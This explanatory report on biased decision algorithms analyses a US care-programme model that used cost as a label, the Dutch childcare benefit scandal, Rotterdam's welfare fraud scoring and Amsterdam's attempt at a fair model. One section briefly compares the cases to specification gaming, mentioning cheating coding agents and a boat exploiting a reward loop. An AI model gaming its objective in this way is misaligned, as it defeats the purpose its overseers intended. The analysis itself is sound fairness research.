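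The researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which measure how severe a disease is. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference. These percentages indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, but the study did not measure how many patients were harmed by missing the programme.

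The explanation is that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, and the gap was still $1,144 when the specific illnesses were the same. Insurers paid less for their surgery and specialists but more for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if care often came late. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes, but they did not measure how much each contributed. These inequalities existed before the software, which gave Black patients lower ranks because of them.

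A hospital could easily have missed the problem. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average White patient at the 50th. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Someone who checked only these figures might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients, but their share above the threshold should have been even larger because they were so much sicker.

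The researchers simulated a ranking with no gap in illness between Black and White patients. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This simulation used conditions that doctors recorded during the year the model was meant to predict, data that no model would have in advance. The simulation therefore measures the size of the disparity and does not forecast what a repaired model would achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) confuses the two when it states that changing the label would have raised the share to 46.5%, since the effect was smaller when the researchers changed the label.

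### Replacing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and excluded race, but each had a different label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions active that year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%, based on records held back from training.

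| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. These programmes exist partly to save money, which they do mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. The group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for almost as much of the spending on such care as the group chosen by total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). Even a hospital interested only in savings would therefore have lost little by ranking patients on illness, though it would have done best with the avoidable-cost label.

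The doctors who made the final decisions did not correct much of the disparity. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled. A simulation that picked patients at random from those with the same scores gave 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The comparison is imperfect because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, but it gives little support to the idea that a doctor's review can make up for a bad label.

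After finishing their work, the researchers contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored data, and the study reports only a plan to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

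### Whether the model gamed anything

One could object that this case doesn't belong with the circling boats and cheating coding agents, because the maker asked for a prediction of cost and got an accurate one. On this view, the mistake was entirely human. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) similarly argues that the decisive problem was a mismatch between the target and the proxy, not model bias in the conventional sense. It adds that the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

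The objection is right that the fault began with the designers' choice of measure. The model exploited no bug and did not tamper with its grading. Nor was this shortcut learning as defined earlier, because past spending has a lasting link to future spending. But most cases of specification gaming begin with a designer's mistake. The designers of the robot arm that flipped its Lego block also rewarded the wrong measurement. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and the model met its objective by a route that defeated this purpose. It ranked people who struggled to get care below equally ill people who got it easily.

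The maker confirmed the finding and began work on a different label, which also suggests that its designers had not meant to ration care by past spending and would not accept this route.

The system in this case had less of its route to discover than the others did. Nobody at OpenAI had foreseen the lagoon route, but anyone who knew that Black patients receive less care could have predicted that a cost label would understate their need. Researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the people who chose the label and with the hospitals that treated a cost prediction as a measure of need. The same reasoning applies to fraud models trained on records of past investigations, as in the Dutch cases below.

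### Later tests of the finding

The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues published only an artificial dataset modelled on them. The maker's replication therefore remains the strongest confirmation of their finding. More recent work has mostly accepted the finding and used it to test new methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method meant to help developers choose a fairer label before they build a full model. The researchers tried it on the same three candidate labels with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to show that a small sample is enough.

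*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for models that may be predicting the wrong thing. The developer lists several outcomes that are acceptable for the model to predict and one that is not. The model passes only if its average error is clearly lower for every acceptable outcome than for the unacceptable one. If a hospital listed chronic conditions as acceptable and high spending as unacceptable, a model built to predict spending would probably fail. However, somebody must first decide that spending is unacceptable, and in 2019 most of the industry treated it as the right thing to predict.

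*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) gives further evidence for replacing a label. It compares models that choose which people without a recorded diabetes diagnosis should have a blood test when only 10% of them can be tested. One model was trained on diagnoses in medical records and the other on measured blood values. Among non-white participants who had diabetic blood values, the first model selected 32% for testing and the second selected 89%. Both models selected the same share of white participants with diabetic blood values.

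The second model achieved this by selecting 74% of non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the first model. Within that group, each model found only about 1.2 times as many cases as random selection would have, and about 3% of the people each selected had diabetic values. The new label therefore moved tests towards a group with many missed cases but did not make each test within that group more likely to find one.

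Measured labels also have faults. Some South Asian and Black people have a higher HbA1c than others with the same blood sugar, which may explain part of the diabetes result. This may also explain part of the HbA1c gap in the care programme study, although the other measures of illness in that study showed a gap in the same direction. A count of chronic conditions is a much better label than cost, but it still depends partly on access to care, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record.

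### US rules since 2019

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the software had broken no regulator's rules when the study appeared. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans discrimination through such tools. It also requires hospitals and other covered bodies to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. They had until May 2025 to comply, according to *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025).

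This duty fits the care programme badly. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that HHS did not require a search for tools whose inputs measure race only indirectly. The cost model used age and sex, so a hospital might have had to review it for that reason, but the list of inputs would not have pointed to a racial disparity that came from the label. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* argues that the duty should cover every tool, because bias can arise whatever the inputs are.

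A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, so the section on decision tools still applies. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a change that could matter more for cases like this one. Under a 2026 rule on Title VI, the civil rights law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, HHS no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact when it burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The cost model is a clear example, since it left out race and the study found no sign of intent. It is uncertain how strictly HHS will now apply the Section 1557 rule to such a model, and La Cava and colleagues warned in 2025 that political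 uncertainty about enforcement made it hard for hospitals to plan.

Hospitals can still check their labels voluntarily, but they do not seem to do so routinely. In January 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP was still calling for equity audits of health AI models and public descriptions of them, according to Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026).

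## Benefit fraud scores in the Netherlands: the childcare scandal and Rotterdam

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made them repay large sums. The affair became public in 2018 and brought down the government in January 2021. The tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check, but nobody has established how much of the harm the model caused, although many people remember the affair as a disaster caused by an algorithm. The evidence is better for a smaller system that the city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation, because journalists obtained the model and ran experiments on it.

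### What happened to the parents

Childcare benefit, which the Netherlands introduced in 2005, pays part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported on the system in 2020. The tax authority paid the benefit, checked the claims and reclaimed money from parents who were not entitled to it.

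Very small mistakes could trigger a demand for repayment. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials could treat a family as fraudsters because of a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share of the fees. Officials then demanded the money back immediately and in one sum. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court upheld their all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which a parent who had received €12,000 in a year and left €300 of fees unpaid could owe the whole €12,000. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and some couples divorced.

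One couple, Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, had to repay tens of thousands of euros, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026). A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully. In 2026 an independent examination found that the affair had psychologically harmed the couple and their children. The couple's lawyer believes this is the first such finding in a civil case.

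### The tax authority's model

In 2013 the tax authority introduced its "risk classification model", which scored each new or renewed application for the risk that it was inaccurate. The model was partly self-learning, so its scoring could change without a programmer rewriting it. Officials reviewed the selected applications by hand but could not see which information had produced a high score. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected and then investigated them.

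One input to the model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch nationality received higher scores. According to a government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's website for official publications, the age of the applicant's citizen service number was another input that carried information about nationality. People born in the Netherlands normally get this number as babies and immigrants get it after they arrive, so an adult with a new number has probably come from abroad. Removing only the citizenship question would have left the model with some of the same information.

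According to *Methodology*, a technical account by the investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, the model also used income, and the data protection authority and the Dutch media criticised this. Poorer parents receive a larger share of their fees as benefit, so under the all-or-nothing rule they could also owe more when an official found a mistake.

In July 2020 the data protection authority concluded that using nationality in the model broke the law. According to another government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, its reasons were that the tax authority did not need the information, because it could have used less intrusive methods, and that using it was discriminatory and therefore improper. People chose nationality as an input, so this part of the case does not fit the definition of an unintended route. Amnesty International treats that choice as a sign that they expected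 some nationalities to commit more fraud than others.

### The model, the law and the officials

Although its report is about the model, Amnesty International calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as one of the ways parents came under investigation and says the extent of its role is unclear.

The model influenced which parents officials checked. Officials decided whether to ask for a missing document before stopping payments, and the recovery rules determined how much parents had to repay for a small mistake. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even if the selection had been unbiased. With a milder rule, the model would still have discriminated by exposing foreign parents to more checks, but many of those checks would have ended in a small correction.

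The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Amnesty International argues that this rewarded officials for seizing money whether or not the accusations were correct.

The compensation scheme gives some idea of what officials did. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for compensation, sets out five criteria for deciding whether officials treated a parent with bias:

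- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was incomplete and did not ask for the rest.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of these criteria refers to a risk score, so the number of recognised victims does not measure what the model did. Palmen adds that a case often has more than one cause.

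In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority.

### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The basic payment includes 25% of the amount at stake and €500 for every six months the problems lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. About 60% of the victims received the minimum, and the average was about €40,400. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, that it had paid more than €1.7 billion in total.

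The number of victims is in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. The state had assumed that the tax authority stopped these parents' benefits without warning them, but postal records suggest that many did receive a letter. Palmen called this account incorrect and incomplete, arguing that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not how parents responded. She refused to reassess the cases. The official figure may therefore be too high, but it leaves out any victims who never applied.

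Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. By June 2026 they had submitted more than 20,000 claims for these losses, and the government wants to settle all claims by the end of 2027. In September, the foundation most claimants choose was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). That month, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of all cases in which authorities had taken victims' children into care would not go ahead for now.

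Two rulings followed on 25 November. In an interim judgment, the district court in The Hague found that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) explains that, according to the court, the state could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would harm the children. On 3 December, three members of parliament questioned the government about the judgment (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The second ruling, from the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concerned parents who suspect that officials wrongly recorded them as guilty of "intent/gross negligence". *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (Raad van State, 2026) explains that the benefits agency must give more information in court when it has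 refused these parents a payment.

### How Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of them to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, and it later handed over the model itself. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it, without names, in a file of charts.

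The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of their last relationship, whether they played sports, and how often they had emailed the city. It also used caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance and ability to influence others.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree asks up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and follows the answers to a number. The first tree makes a rough prediction. Training then adds a second tree to reduce the errors that remain, and so on up to 500 trees. In the usual form of this method, the score is

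p = 1 / (1 + e^−(f₀ + f₁ + … + f₅₀₀))

where f₀ is a starting value and each of the other terms is the number from one tree. The result lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can read the effect of being a parent or a woman from a single tree, because the effect depends on the other answers and is spread over hundreds of trees.

The city ranked everyone by this score and referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation. In practice it investigated about 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, and it did not always investigate the same person in consecutive years. In some cases, investigators checked bank statements or proof of address. In others, they visited people's homes and reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. The city cut or ended some people's benefits, or demanded large repayments, because of small errors. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, told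 the journalists that repeated investigations had damaged her mental and physical health, although she had done nothing wrong.

As in the childcare scandal, the model was only one part of the process. It selected people for investigation, welfare law required recipients to report changes in their circumstances, and officials decided how to investigate and what to do about errors.

### Labels from past investigations

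The model learned from data on people the city had already investigated. The label was "yes fraud" if investigators had found a violation and "no fraud" if they had not. It covered both accidental and deliberate violations, so the model was partly predicting who would break the rules by mistake. Like the cost label in the American care programme, this label was a doubtful proxy. A person who struggles to read official letters in Dutch may well break reporting rules more often without being more dishonest.

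The city had also chosen some of these people at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some through themed investigations, in which officials might check all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The training data combined the results of all these methods.

In an invented example, 20% of women and 20% of men have broken a rule. Investigators find a violation in half of the cases that follow a tip and in 20% of those they pick at random. More tips concern women than men.

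| Group | After a tip | At random | Violations found | Rate in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 women | 400 | 100 | 200 + 20 | 44% |
| 500 men | 100 | 400 | 50 + 80 | 26% |

A model trained on these records will give women higher scores, although women and men break the rules equally often, because it has learned how investigators selected people from each group. As with the cows and camels, testing the model on held-back cases from the same records would not reveal the problem.

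Lighthouse Reports could not check whether this happened in Rotterdam, because the city withheld the labels and the records of how it had selected each person. But the training data did not represent the city's welfare recipients. About half of the people in it had a violation on record, whereas investigators found one in about 21% of a random sample. More than a third of the training cases must have been selected non-randomly to raise the rate to 50%, even if non-random selection had always uncovered a violation.

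The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Age was still the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and the model gave younger people higher scores. If the 52 had been a random sample and half of them had broken a rule, the estimated rate of rule-breaking among young people would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. But they were probably not a random sample, and many of them could have come from a themed investigation of young men.

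### Who received high scores

The journalists used the same kind of test as the researchers who swapped markers on chest X-rays. They made two copies of the training data, set one characteristic to a different value in each, and compared the scores. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They counted a person as flagged if the score was above the cutoff for the top tenth of scores in the original data.

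| Comparison | How much more likely the first group was to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch / strong Dutch, across all the language inputs | 2.22 times |
| Language requirement not passed / passed 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times |
| Woman / man | 1.25 times |
| Mother with money problems / man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother / single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

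These results are good evidence of how the model worked, because the journalists ran the actual model and changed only the stated characteristics. They also compared real groups in the data, and the results sometimes differed. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the people flagged as in the whole training data. But when the journalists changed only the number of children, giving everyone one child, the share of people above the threshold rose only to 1.09 times the normal level, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that tend to go with being a parent. Women's average score, by contrast, was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other characteristics were partly hiding the effect of gender.

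The input that recorded whether someone was single had little effect on the score, although news coverage often described the model's typical target as a single mother. The highest-scoring version of the mother in the table had children, had spent two years in her current or last relationship, and had been in financial difficulty for 500 days. When the journalists also set the age to 28, more than 28% of the people in the altered data scored above the threshold.

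The language results are the most serious legally because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin. The pattern was not uniform, as Turkish speakers were flagged less often than average. Many people had the language code "0", which the city could not explain, and they were flagged more often than average.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have recognised the bias before it used the model, by examining the list of inputs in the light of how Dutch welfare offices had long treated migrant mothers. This is convincing for inputs such as Dutch fluency, which the Rotterdam Court of Audit also identified as a risk. A list of inputs could not have shown how strongly each one would affect the score, or that the training data contained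 only 52 young people.

### How well the model found violations

The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that uncover a violation, and that share is 21% under random selection, it would be about 31.5% with the model. Out of 1,000 investigations, 315 would uncover a violation instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be false positives. The gain could be smaller in practice if the city measured it on records as unrepresentative as the training data.

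Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for the journalists, described the model as "essentially random guessing". She based this on its ROC curve, which lay only slightly above the line for random guessing. Her description is too strong if the 50% gain is real, because an extra 105 violations per 1,000 investigations is well above chance. But the extra violations include accidental ones, and the city found them by investigating some groups much more than others.

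### What the audit could not show

Without the labels, Lighthouse Reports could not calculate error rates for different groups. It could show that women received higher scores, but not whether investigators cleared flagged women more often than flagged men. Some groups may break the rules more often, and a model that predicts violations correctly would then give them higher scores. Equal selection rates are only one measure of fairness and can conflict with others, as Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model shows. Even a difference in recorded violations would not prove that one group broke the rules more often, because it could reflect where officials had looked.

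The journalists ran their tests on the training data, in which scores tended to be higher than among welfare recipients in general. Changing one characteristic sometimes produced an unlikely person, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data designed to resemble the real records and mostly got similar results. The findings apply to the version of the model Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021, although about 70% of its inputs had also been in the first version.

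Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed which inputs the model used four times but could not remove the bias, and it stopped using the model in 2021, well before the journalists published their results. It also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. The city's code contained a test for whether the model selected some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had run the test.

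The city defended the purpose of the checks, telling the journalists that finding changes in people's circumstances early prevents them from receiving too much or too little money for a long time. This is a fair argument for investigations in general, since a late correction creates a larger debt, but it does not justify choosing people by their command of Dutch.

### How a feedback loop grows

The city retrained its model every year, and the new data included people whom the previous version had selected. This can create a feedback loop. In an invented example, 20% of the people in each of two districts have broken a rule. An agency has made 60 checks in District A and found 12 violations, and 40 checks in District B and found 8. From now on it makes 100 checks a year, all in the district with more recorded violations.

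| Time | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| After one year | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| After two years | 52 | 8 | 87% |
| After three years | 72 | 8 | 90% |

The record makes District A look far worse, although the two districts are identical. If the agency instead divided the checks in proportion to the record, it would make 60 in A and 40 in B every year and find about 12 violations in A and 8 in B. The original imbalance would persist, and each year's results would seem to confirm it.

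Researchers have studied this problem most closely in policing. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published crime prediction algorithm to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded most offences in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods, and the algorithm would have sent officers back there. When Lum and Isaac simulated police recording 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions for those places rose further.

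*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses the loop mathematically, using an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day, a randomly drawn ball determines which district the police patrol. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the police find a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When one district has even slightly more crime, its colour eventually takes over the urn, and almost all patrols go there. When the districts have equal crime, the final split depends on the starting balls and early luck.

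As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose giving a discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the place. In the example with 60 and 40 checks, dividing each district's violations by its share of the checks gives 20 for both (12 / 0.6 and 8 / 0.4). The correction cannot help an agency that makes no checks in District B, because there are no recorded violations there to reweight.

Both studies used simulations or mathematics and did not observe police acting on the predictions. Unlike the models in those studies, Rotterdam's learned from investigations that found nothing as well as from those that found a violation, so extra checks in one group would not automatically raise that group's score. If the model overestimated a group's risk, more investigations could correct the mistake over time, provided that investigators did not search flagged people more thoroughly than others.

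The opposite mistake, underestimating a group's risk, is harder to correct because the city would seldom investigate the group's members and would collect little evidence that the score was wrong. Rotterdam's random sample offered some protection, because anyone could be chosen for it. Nobody has measured whether a feedback loop developed there. A larger random sample would have made one less likely, but about four in five people in it would have faced an investigation despite breaking no rules.

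## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

In 2019, while Rotterdam was still scoring its welfare recipients, Amsterdam officials began work on a fraud model that they wanted to be fair. They knew about the childcare scandal, and their city had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors. This time they tested the model for bias before using it, but it still failed in its first live trial.

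Most of the evidence comes from two pieces by the same investigative team: an audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports), and an article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals, which they had to trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

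### What the model did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. The new model, Smart Check, would take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find a larger share of applications with real errors. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

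According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the application.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. None of them recorded sex, nationality or age, and the designers also left out postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which in its usual form learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Staff could see how much each input contributed to a score, which was impossible with the hundreds of decision trees in Rotterdam's model. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

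The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce the investigators' habits, as in Rotterdam. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### How permitted inputs can stand in for origin

Inputs that do not mention nationality can still carry information about it, as the citizen service number did in the tax authority's model. In an invented example, 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 15% of Dutch applicants have had more than three addresses. A rule that flags everyone in this group, without using nationality, will flag non-Dutch applicants almost three times as often as Dutch applicants.

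The city knew that an input can act as a proxy for a characteristic the model isn't given. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that a postcode can do this. An explainable design gives only partial protection. The curve for addresses would show staff that having had many addresses raises the score, but not that this is more common among migrants. Finding this out requires comparing the results for each group. Nobody has established which of Smart Check's 15 inputs were responsible for the differences between groups.

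### Four measures of the same errors

Lighthouse Reports published error figures for the first version of the model. The counts below are reconstructed from its percentages, scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group and rounded. "Blameless" means human reviewers saw no need for an investigation.

| Applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 353 | 209 |
| Flagged, blameless | 177 | 137 |
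| Not flagged, worth investigating | 244 | 261 |
| Not flagged, blameless | 226 | 393 |

Each common measure of fairness divides one part of this table by another.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | All flagged / all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Blameless flagged / all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | Blameless flagged / all blameless | 43.88% | 25.86% |
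| False positive share | Blameless flagged / all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on one measure, the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. It treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. For example, a blameless non-Dutch applicant was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch one.

The measures conflict because 597 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were labelled "worth investigating", compared with 470 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants. The model flagged many more non-Dutch applicants, and a larger share of those flags were correct, so their false discovery rate was lower. But it wrongly flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who were not labelled "worth investigating", compared with 137 of the 530 Dutch applicants without that label.

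### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, and let the detection rate be the share of those people whom the model flags. Among n people, the model then makes n × p × (detection rate) correct flags and n × (1 − p) × (false positive rate) wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also FDR / (1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

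false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × detection rate

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equivalent formula while studying a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. If two groups have different values of p but the same false discovery rate, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same detection rate. The main exception is a model that never flags a blameless person.

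With Amsterdam's figures, p / (1 − p) is 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. If the model had had the non-Dutch false discovery rate (33.33%) and detection rate (59%) for both groups, it would still have flagged about 44% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 26% of blameless Dutch ones.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. It considers three conditions: a score of 0.6 should mean a 60% chance of the predicted outcome in every group, blameless people should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who are not blameless. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in every group. If they hold approximately, one of those two exceptions must also hold approximately. The theorem applies to any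 method of assigning risk, including human judgement, so returning to caseworkers would not remove the conflict.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A perfect model would wrongly flag no one in either group, and the gap in selection rates would fall from about 18 percentage points to 13.

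The theorems also assume the labels are correct. The 60% and 47% in this example are based on reviewers' judgments, and if reviewers judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the real difference may be smaller or absent. Both rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so they are weak evidence about applicants in general.

### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too narrowly focused on efficiency. The false positive share also has the practical advantage that it can be calculated by checking only the people the model flagged.

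The choice still favours one idea of fairness over another. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group would have met the city's standard. But at the rates in the example, it would have flagged 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of blameless Dutch ones.

The city's handbook has a decision tree for choosing a measure, which recommends comparing error rates only when developers trust the labels. Otherwise, it suggests alternatives such as checking whether a decision would change if the person belonged to another group. The city admitted that its labels were subjective, so under its own guidance it had reason to doubt every error rate it calculated.

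### The first test and the repair

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

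The city also measured the errors of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, more often wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The team then reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts during training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give the standard formula:

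weight = (share of cases in the group × share with the label) / share with both

In an invented set of 1,000 past cases, 400 people have a non-Western nationality, and half of all cases are worth investigating.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.83 | 200 |
| Non-Western, blameless | 160 | 1.25 | 200 |
| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 1.15 | 300 |
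| Western, blameless | 340 | 0.88 | 300 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 43% of the Western ones are worth investigating. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so an input that only signals nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. The weights affect only training, and the finished model does not need anyone's nationality as an input. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions as those in the table.

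Reweighting removes differences between groups in the training data, whether they are real or come from biased labels. It also balances only the groups that developers choose, and Amsterdam corrected for nationality alone.

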